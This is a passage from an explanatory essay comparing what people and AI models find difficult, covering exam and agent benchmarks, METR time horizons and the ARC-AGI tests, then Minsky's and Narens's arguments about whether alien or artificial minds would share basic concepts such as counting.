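Almost all the mismatches were questions that were hard for people but easy for models. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4 per cent were easy enough for over 90 per cent of the models to answer, compared with 32.2 per cent for SAT mathematics. In the easiest third for people, most models failed on no more than 1.3 per cent of the questions in any of the four sets. An exam question of this kind that is easy for a student will probably be easy for a model too, but difficulty for a student is a much weaker guide to difficulty for a model.

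Zhou and colleagues, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But the researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which people could count on the models to make no mistakes. Newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question.

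That problem may no longer show up much on exams like these, but it is easy to find on other tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents, models that use a computer by clicking and typing. It classes tasks as easy, medium or hard for people by how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3 per cent were also hard for agents, which fits the idea that difficulty carries over. But 44.4 per cent of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents too. For example, an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up window, which a person can do without thinking.

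*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis, looks like stronger evidence against shared difficulty. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers, and found no reliable link between how hard the marking was for people and for models. Some questions that were among the easiest for human markers were the hardest for the models.

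Hardy measured difficulty for people in an unusual way, though, by how much human markers disagreed with one another. Markers can disagree because the instructions are vague, even if each of them finds the job easy. He measured the models' success by their agreement with human marks, so where the markers disagreed, there was no firm right answer. All 890 results also concern the same ten questions. In his most cautious analysis, the 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from −0.27 to 0.28, which is compatible with a modest link in either direction.

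Judging what people find hard is different from finding the same things hard. A good teacher finds long division easy but still knows which steps will confuse a ten-year-old. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of judgment by showing each model a question with its correct answer and asking how difficult it was. Averaged over the four exams, the correlation between the model's ratings and the students' results was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty best on a large reading and writing test, while the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate it.

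Asking the models to act like weak students barely helped. Their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, so they still correctly answered questions that a struggling student would have missed. The models' difficulty ratings were also weak predictors of their own mistakes. When a model got one question right and another wrong, it rated the one it got wrong as harder about 56 per cent of the time on average, where chance is 50 per cent.

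Li and colleagues conclude that the models' actual failures correlate with human difficulty even less than their difficulty ratings do. This holds only for the models that are better at rating difficulty. Across all 21 models, ratings have an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty, the same as the average of the four correlations based on actual failures.

### How long the task takes a person

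Many tasks have no large group of test-takers, so nobody knows what share of people would fail. Researchers can instead measure difficulty by timing a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses this method for its widely cited chart of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains the method and reanalyses the data.

METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly to do with software, and had software engineers attempt them, typically about four per task. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. Models then attempt each task, usually several times. For each model, METR's original method fits a curve relating its chance of success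 p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the human time doubles. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the human time at which p is one half, so t = 2^(α/β). The formula does not use the time the model takes. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. If β were 0.6 (an invented value), GPT-4 would succeed on about 35 per cent of eight-minute tasks and 23 per cent of sixteen-minute ones.

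Human time is a very good guide to how hard these tasks are for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each of 170 METR tasks for models from the models' successes and failures alone. These estimates fit the logarithm of the human times with an R² of 0.81, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9, which is far higher than any found on the exams.

The range of task lengths probably explains much of the contrast. METR's tasks take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours, while most exam questions take a few minutes at most. Similarly, age predicts height very well across all children but hardly at all within one school class.

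Nguyen and Fithian found that, among tasks in METR's data that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were scarcely harder for the models than shorter ones. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A curve that allowed for this flat range predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

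Repeated attempts also show that the time a task takes people does not capture everything that makes it hard for a model. If it did, a model attempting the same task several times would get mixed results more often. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60 per cent of the sets of runs would then be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83 per cent. Evidently, a model can reliably complete one task and reliably fail another that takes an engineer just as long.

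The fit between human time and model success is weaker outside METR's software tasks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues got an R² of 0.45 after leaving out the challenges that no model had solved, though 92.3 per cent of their predicted times were within a factor of two of the real ones. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and success on tasks that involve understanding video. Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically useful work. Another exception is the set of tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that are quick for people but difficult for models. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect this, since a moving pop-up window mainly tests perception and timing.

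The time a person needs for a task can predict a machine's success because longer tasks have more steps, and each step is a chance to go wrong. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that AI agents face a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person, which would give each agent something like a half-life. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

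*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because the tasks themselves differ. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each ten-minute stretch of one kind of task and a 90 per cent chance for another kind, and attempts equal numbers of both. It gets through the first stretch in 70 per cent of attempts. Of the attempts still going, 76 per cent get through the second stretch, and 81 per cent of those get through the third. The rate rises because attempts at the harder tasks fail sooner and make up less of what remains, even though the agent's chance of getting through a stretch of either kind stays the same.

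### The influence of human writing

Because language models learn from text that people wrote, questions that are harder for people could also be harder for models, even if no general law makes difficulty carry over between different kinds of minds. People write more about familiar things, so models train on more text about what people already know well. If a model learned from something else, the resemblance might disappear.

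The Dutch puzzles fit this explanation. Van Noord and Voors checked how often each answer appears in a large collection of Dutch news. Both models and people did better on puzzles with more common answers, with a correlation between frequency and accuracy of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Accuracy also correlated with the number of views of related Wikipedia pages, at 0.25 for models and 0.28 for people.

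An ordinary keyword search of the Dutch Wikipedia descriptions on which the puzzles were based ranked the right answer first out of 2,087 candidates for 69 per cent of the puzzles. A model could therefore solve many of them by remembering Wikipedia. Remembering it can't be sufficient, though, since none of the models with publicly available weights reached 40 per cent, and some of them have presumably seen a good deal of Dutch Wikipedia.

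Correlations like these don't show that the training text *causes* the shared ordering. A better experiment would be to train one architecture on different collections of text and see whether the difficulty ordering changed. The Dutch study comes closest to this by comparing two models before and after further training on Dutch. The share of puzzles solved rose from 5.1 to 14.8 per cent for one model and from 14.2 to 15.0 per cent for the other, and the second increase could easily be chance. But these scores only measure how many puzzles each model solved, which can rise without changing the difficulty ordering.

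Training on human writing can also make the two orderings differ. A medical student may have read about a rare disease once, two years before the exam. A model may have met the same disease in dozens of textbooks and articles during training, and it doesn't have to revise. That would help explain why the correlation was lowest for medicine, where many questions are hard for people because there is so much to remember. The correlation was highest for mathematics, which depends less on recall.

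None of these studies included a system that had learned without human text, so they can't show whether the resemblance would hold for one. The argument about accumulating mistakes is more likely to be a general rule, because it applies to anything that sometimes makes mistakes and can't always recover. But it explains only why a long task is harder than a short one made of similar steps. Which steps are hard still depends on the system, as shown by the agents that couldn't get past a pop-up window.

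## Puzzles designed to be easy for people: the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that he expected ordinary people to solve without practice and existing machine-learning methods to fail at. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, renamed the test ARC-AGI-1 and added ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the design guideline as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the foundation is looking for tasks on which difficulty does not carry over from people to AI.

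Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things the same way. A chess program gives no such assurance. He defined intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are whatever the learner knows or assumes before it starts. Schematically, each task contributes

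skill × generalisation / (priors + experience)

to the total, where generalisation reflects how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. If two systems become equally good at the same new tasks, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is the more intelligent.

Chollet thought it impractical to measure priors in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors openly. ARC's list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the knowledge human infants are born with. The list includes the ideas that objects hold together, persist when hidden, and affect one another by contact. It also includes the idea of pursuing goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

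### A small puzzle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Here is an invented puzzle modelled on one of Chollet's, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
            Input           Output
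Example 1   R R . . . B     . . . R R B
            . R . . . B     . . . . R B

Example 2   . R . . B       . . . R B
            . R . . B       . . . R B

Test        R R R . . B     ?
            R . . . . B
```

Most people will see a red shape and a blue wall. The shape moves three columns to the right in the first example and two in the second, so the distance isn't fixed, and in both cases it stops at the wall. In the test grid it has to move two columns:

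```
. . R R R B
. . R . . B
```

Another rule fits both examples equally well, which is to slide each red cell separately until something blocks it. That gives a different answer:

```
. . R R R B
. . . . R B
```

The examples don't favour either answer. People choose the first because they take touching red cells to be one solid thing, as Chollet's list assumes. (A good puzzle-writer would add an example to settle the matter. Chollet allowed three attempts partly because some puzzles might be slightly ambiguous.)

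### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go".

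The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the test is scored. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a* actions, its score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, and a level that the machine doesn't finish scores zero.

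The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at the launch in March 2026 the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten players, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent. The foundation's revised paper of April gives the same model 0.50 per cent.

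### How easy the tests are for people

For ARC-AGI-1, the foundation relied on two testers, one of whom solved 97 per cent of the private puzzles and the other 98 per cent. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) reports lower scores on the public puzzles. Its 1,729 participants solved, on average, 76.2 per cent of the training puzzles and 64.2 per cent of the evaluation puzzles.

The foundation ran its own tests with people for the later versions. For ARC-AGI-2, it paid 407 people to work through candidate puzzles, and they succeeded in 62 per cent of their attempts. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, it brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each candidate game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level.

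The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some untrained people beat each game on their first try, not that a typical person beats all of them. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, wrote that humans "reliably score >90%". But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI was defending its own model's result, but the scoring rule would lead us to expect a figure well below 100. About half of the people who finish a level use more actions than the baseline, and those who give up get nothing for the levels they didn't reach.

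### The machines catch up

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winning program of 2020 solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was still around 34 per cent. Late that year a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 88 per cent at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

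ARC-AGI-2 reopened the gap between people and AI models. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 53 per cent on the old test and 3 per cent on the new one, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as little better than noise. By the end of the year ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported.

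ARC-AGI-3 went the same way in six months. These are scores on its private games with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes each frame to the model and returns the model's move to the game:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. In the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly predicted that machines would need far more exploration than people, even on games they could win.

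In November 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reported an official score of only 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's public competition. This low score isn't a step backwards, because competition entries run for at most nine hours without network access and so can't use a commercial model such as Astra.

### What the harness left out

A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this, because the harness deleted its private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

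The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If each move returns one frame and each cell takes one character, the history can hold about 40 frames. A later level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of the level before reaching the end. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised the old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

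Astra's results also indicate that a good part of the apparent difficulty in learning new games was difficulty in remembering them. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result without those features.

The standard harness may still be fair. The foundation wants one simple set-up for every company's models, and thinks a truly general system should manage by choosing what to write in its notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not a harness made for the benchmark. Hand-made harnesses can be very narrow. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

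The foundation cites the Duke result as evidence that models have no trouble perceiving the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. People see a coloured picture, whereas the models in these tests receive up to 4,096 cells per frame as text. The Duke harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have helped it interpret those cells, so the model's success doesn't rule out a problem with perception.

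### A real difference or a passing one

In July 2026 OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that some untrained people finish in minutes. The human difficulty ordering was plainly wrong for that model in that harness. Astra's later success doesn't change this, but it does show that the difference wasn't a permanent feature of language models. Which tasks are harder than others depends on the particular system, including its training and memory, and can change within months.

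Memory settings can't explain the whole change. Even with its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones that Astra nearly completed. Astra must have been better at the games themselves, and practice on similar puzzles could be part of the reason.

Other models show some evidence of such practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, though nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older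 model. This is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't prove it.

This matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, because practice increases skill without increasing intelligence. But the action count doesn't include earlier experience, such as any puzzles a model trained on or the decades an adult tester has spent handling objects and perhaps playing video games.

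Results from the two grid tests are also mixed on whether difficulty carries over *within* a family of puzzles. People take several times as long on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and o3 does much worse on them too. Yet people's success rates are similar, at 66 per cent of attempts on the final ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 64.2 per cent in LeGris and Vong's study of ARC-AGI-1, although the testers and conditions differed. The foundation chose the new puzzles partly to defeat search programs, and that choice may explain more of o3's drop in score than whatever slowed people down.

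### Minds without human priors

Chollet himself says that comparing two systems makes sense only if their priors are similar. In the red-shape puzzle, a learner that treats every cell as independent could find a rule that fits the two examples as quickly as a person does, and still score zero. The score can't distinguish this learner from a slow one. Someone could also build the reverse test, with patterns that are obvious when text is split into pieces the way a language model splits it but nearly invisible to people. People would do badly on it, but nobody would call them unintelligent for that.

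High scores are also ambiguous, since they can show that a puzzle is easy for a machine without showing that the machine has the concept of an object. If the red shape in the test had been a plain rectangle, both rules would have given the right answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which treats accuracy and the use of humanlike abstractions as separate questions, found that models given a related set of puzzles as text came close to human accuracy and sometimes exceeded it.

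Language models aren't a clean test of a mind without these priors, because they train on human writing, which is full of objects and numbers. ARC Prize reports that Astra's notes on the games used its own compact shorthand to track objects, their positions and the rules they followed. To allow a closer comparison of people and models, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and gathered published runs by models.

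*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and that what infants know innately was still an open question. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a successor that tests learning over a long stream of tasks, still assumes an understanding of objects and counting. If these concepts are peculiar to how human infants start out, the tests measure how well a machine learns from a human starting point. But if any mind in a world of separate things would need them, the tests depend much less on human psychology than Chollet's list suggests.

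## Counting machines: Minsky's argument that aliens would share our basic ideas

Chollet took the ideas on his list, such as objects, goals and counting, from research on human infants. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, had argued that such ideas have little to do with being human. He thought people and aliens could converse, if the aliens wanted to, because evolution would have led both to the same basic ideas. He warned that his arguments were "very weak" and that he would pretend otherwise for brevity.

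Minsky claimed that aliens would converge on our basic ideas, but he didn't expect them to find the same things difficult. He suggested that some might be astonished that we find it easy to stand on two feet. He limited the claim to creatures that solve new, hard problems quickly. Coral animals build on a larger scale than the Pyramids, but he saw no point in talking to them, because their way of building evolved and they can't solve other problems.

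### Limited resources and isolated ideas

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. According to Minsky's *economics* principle, these limits force it to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and to remember procedures that have worked.

Minsky's best support for the principle is a calculation about memory. Fifty features can be combined in about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) ways, so a creature that stored scenes whole would almost never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. If it instead divided scenes into things that stay partly the same, what it learned at one river could help it at another.

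An imaginary critic in the paper suggests that aliens might perceive the world as a continuous flow, without dividing it up. Minsky replies that this would put them at a serious disadvantage. Brains need food, and a creature that divides a scene into parts needs less brain because it can use the same machinery on each part in turn. But this argument shows only that a mind needs parts it can recognise again. Minsky says that by "objects" he means predictable elements of a description. A creature that divided the world into smells would have those too, but it might have no concept that matches our idea of a solid thing.

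His *sparseness* principle is meant to explain why very different searches would find the same ideas. When simple processes produce two similar things, he wrote, the things "will tend to be identical", because there are very few simple processes. For example, only 4,096 programs are twelve binary digits long. If one of them prints a particular string of 1,000 binary digits, about half a million other strings differ from it in just one or two places. The remaining short programs can print only a small fraction of these, so most things that closely resemble a simple thing aren't simple themselves.

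### The machines that counted

Minsky supported sparseness with an experiment that he and his student Daniel Bobrow had done. They listed the smallest Turing machines and looked at what each one did. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along a tape of cells, following a table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol in the current cell. It specifies what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next.

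According to Wolfram Science's *[One-sided] Turing machines*, Minsky and Bobrow studied the machines with two states and two symbols in 1961. This is probably the experiment Minsky had in mind. Such a machine has four rules, each with two options for the symbol, two for the direction and two for the next state, so there are 8⁴, or 4,096, possible machines.

Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a row of symbols by one. Minsky called these A-machines and thought they must be the seeds of arithmetic. He expected B-machines, his name for machines that count in a truly different way, to be so much more complicated that any growing mind would find many A-machines first.

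An A-machine doesn't have the concept of a number, though. A single rule that writes a 1, moves right and repeats can make a row of 1s grow, just as an icicle gets longer with every drip. Minsky needs a further step from a process *we* can describe as counting to a mind that uses that process to keep track of things.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) took this kind of search much further in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, sorting 181,385,789 five-state machines into those that eventually halt and those that run for ever. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. Five of the 13 run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. Another has two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), so 17, which is 13 + 3 + 1, is written 100101.

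These machines partly support Minsky, since counting turns up again with the same numbers in different notations. But they also show that his result doesn't hold much beyond the smallest machines. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, and that behavior is interesting but isn't counting. The project's only aim was to find out which machines halt, so its results don't show how common counting is among the rest.

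### Arithmetic without 4

Minsky also argued that arithmetic can't be changed slightly, and invited readers to try leaving out the number 4, so that we count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. If 2 + 2 has no answer, then neither does (2 + 2) + 1, although 2 + (2 + 1) is still 5. If we decide that 2 + 2 is 5 and change nothing else, then (2 + 2) + 1 is 6, while 2 + (2 + 1) is 5. Either way, the sum depends on how we group the numbers.

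To repair this, we have to change the other sums as well. Now 5 is even, because it is 2 + 2, and so are 7 and 9. The sum 5 + 5 is 9, because 5 is now the fourth number and 9 is the eighth:

| Place in the sequence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| New name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Everything that used to be true of 4 is now true of 5, so we have renamed the numbers without changing arithmetic.

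Minsky then tried making two numbers equal, say 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 is 3. He called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, since six sheep would count as none. (They work well for things that repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week.) From examples like these he concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it "or else unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

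That claim is too strong, because Minsky's last example depends on subtraction. In a system with only addition and multiplication, 4 can consistently equal 5. Adding 1 to both sides repeatedly gives 5 = 6, 6 = 7, and so on, so all the numbers from 4 up become one number, which we can call "many". Then 2 + 1 is still 3, 3 + 3 is many, and the way we group numbers never affects their sum. This system would suit an animal that never needs to tell five rivals from six. Minsky could reply that it is too crude to count as similar to arithmetic, since many minus one has no definite answer. But he admitted that whether two ideas are similar depends on what we want to use them for.

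The exercise with the missing 4 shows that if a mind has numbers that obey the usual rules and never run out or repeat, they are our numbers under other names. It doesn't show that a mind will have such numbers. To argue that, Minsky relied on the Turing machines and on the assumption that evolution tries simple things first.

Minsky accepted several limits to his argument. Aliens might have evolved so far beyond us that we couldn't understand what mattered to them. His arguments might apply only to earlier stages, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He hoped, though, that even advanced minds would keep some way of accounting for space and time. He also expected sparseness to fail at some point for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. He worked through only arithmetic, and he only suspected that objects, causes and goals are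 isolated in the same way.

### Simple on which machine?

Minsky's machines write on an endless row of cells, so they can easily keep adding one more symbol forever. If the basic part were instead a wheel with six teeth, the simplest arithmetic would be one in which 6 equals 0, and counting any higher would take extra wheels. An idea that is simple for one kind of machine can therefore be complicated for another.

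The mathematics of description length makes this precise. Let K_V(x) be the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that makes computer V print x. A universal computer can imitate any other if its program begins with suitable instructions. The *invariance theorem*, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states and proves, is that for a suitable universal computer U and any computer V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

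K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove this, we put the instructions that make U imitate V in front of the shortest program that prints x on V. The combined program prints x on U, and c is the length of the added instructions, which doesn't depend on x.

If V is universal in the same way, there is also a constant d such that K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. For a file of many millions of digits, a few hundred or thousand extra digits hardly matter, so mathematicians usually ignore the constants.

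Minsky's machines need only short descriptions, since twelve binary digits are enough to pick out one of the 4,096. Suppose computer V needs 12 digits to describe an A-machine and 60 to describe some B-machine. On U, the A-machine could need as many as 12 + c digits and the B-machine as few as 60 − d. The theorem guarantees that the A-machine also has the shorter description on U only if c + d is less than 48. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, expected reasonable computers to differ by hundreds of digits and not by tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of digits matters little for long files, but it would be more than enough to reverse this ordering.

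Unreasonable computers can differ far more. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and the results of a million coin tosses. He then describes a second computer on which the one-digit program 0 prints all million results. If a program begins with 1, the second computer ignores that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would, so it is also universal. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the reverse case, a universal computer on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length.

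Most people would call these computers rigged, but it is hard to define "rigged" without already knowing which things are simple. Müller tried to define it by how hard a computer is to imitate. His rigged computer needs only one extra digit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs the million coin tosses to imitate the rigged one. He imagined universal computers imitating one another at random, hoping that the process would settle on the natural ones in the long run. He proved that it doesn't settle when all computers are included. He also argued that every other attempt must fail, because anyone can swap the names of the outputs and get an equally good computer.

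A defender of Minsky can reply that evolution doesn't choose from all possible computers. Something would have to put the million coin tosses into the rigged one, and brains have to grow from small beginnings under the same laws of physics everywhere. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If physics and the need to find food explain why aliens would count as we do, then economics is doing the work that Minsky assigned to sparseness. The conclusion also wouldn't cover a machine whose designers gave it an unusual starting point. (For artificial systems, researchers can test convergence directly, by comparing what separately trained networks represent.)

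### Calculating without the idea of a number

The psychologist Louis Narens noticed that arguments for universal concepts often amount to someone being unable to imagine an alternative. In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, he proposed a way to challenge them. A critic can show that a concept isn't universal by finding another system that serves the same purpose and proving that the concept can't be derived within that system.

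His example is the algebra of the real numbers, which include all the fractions and numbers such as π. The system has 0, 1, addition, multiplication, "less than" and the ordinary logical words. It can express any particular whole number, since 2 is 1 + 1 and 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, and it can prove that 2 × 3 = 6. It is enough for every sum an engineer needs, but it can't express the general idea of a whole number, because no formula in it is true of all the whole numbers and nothing else.

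The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some formula did pick out the whole numbers.
2. The system would then contain ordinary arithmetic.
3. By results of Kurt Gödel and Raphael Robinson, its axioms would leave some statements undecided.
4. Alfred Tarski and J. C. C. McKinsey showed that they leave none undecided, so there can be no such formula.

Narens advised against using prime numbers to get aliens' attention. The general definition of a prime refers to all the whole numbers, and he suspected that people form the idea of all the whole numbers by reflecting on the grammar of their own expressions, as when they notice that they can always write another "+ 1". He also suspected that other intelligent species might not do this. He was more confident about geometry, because any species that builds equipment and launches things into space has to move rigid objects around.

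However, Narens was discussing civilisations that can send signals between stars, and they presumably have some mathematics of waves. If we add the sine function to his system, the whole numbers become definable as the values of x, from zero upwards, for which sin(πx) = 0. His proof therefore doesn't apply to a civilisation with that much mathematics, though such a civilisation might still never single those numbers out.

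### Whether knowledge has near alternatives

The concept of knowledge looks much less isolated than arithmetic, where changing one sum creates contradictions throughout the system. If Henry is looking at the only real barn among façades, we can change our minds about whether he knows it is a barn without having to change anything else. Justified true belief, reliable true belief and safe true belief agree in most everyday cases, and none is vastly more complicated than the others. Minsky thought that two people who use a word the same way can trust that they mean the same thing, because one of any two rival meanings will probably be far more complicated. His argument therefore doesn't assure us that people who use "know" the same way mean the same thing by it.

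Someone who takes knowledge as basic could turn this around and say that knowing is the simple idea, while the philosophers' definitions are imitations that get longer with every new counterexample. Sparseness would lead us to expect roughly this of definitions that resemble a simple idea without being identical to it. But we would need some other reason to think that knowing is simple. It may feel simple to us, but Minsky warned that introspection is no guide to whether an idea is simple.

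Narens's method suggests a better test: look for a system that serves the same purpose as knowledge without containing it. An obvious candidate is calibrated probability. An agent is calibrated if claims it gives a 70 per cent probability turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. It can then decide what to do by weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

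Probability alone doesn't seem to determine whether someone knows something. If you hold one of a million tickets in a fair lottery, the probability that you will lose is 99.9999 per cent, but many philosophers deny that you know before the draw that you will lose. The same philosophers would usually say that you can learn a football score from a newspaper, even if misprints are more common than one in a million, so no probability cut-off gives the right answer in both cases.

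Timothy Williamson uses knowledge to explain why a burglar keeps searching a house for a diamond, but probability may explain it too. Suppose two burglars each give a 95 per cent probability that the diamond is in the house. The first spreads this evenly over ten hiding places, one of them under the bed. The second, who has heard a false report, puts 90 per cent on the bed and 5 per cent on the rest of the house. Both look under the bed and find nothing. The first burglar's probability that the diamond is in the house falls only to about 94 per cent (0.855/0.905), while the second's falls to 50 per cent (0.05/0.10). This difference can explain why the first stays and the second may leave, without assuming that either of them knows anything.

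Useful probabilities have to distinguish one case from another as well as be calibrated. A forecaster who gives the same 30 per cent chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. Distinguishing cases takes a lot of memory. A complete table of probabilities for every combination of 50 yes-or-no features would need about a quadrillion entries, the same number Minsky used to argue against storing scenes whole. A mind with limited memory has to take shortcuts, and one of the most useful is to treat many things as settled and reason from them.

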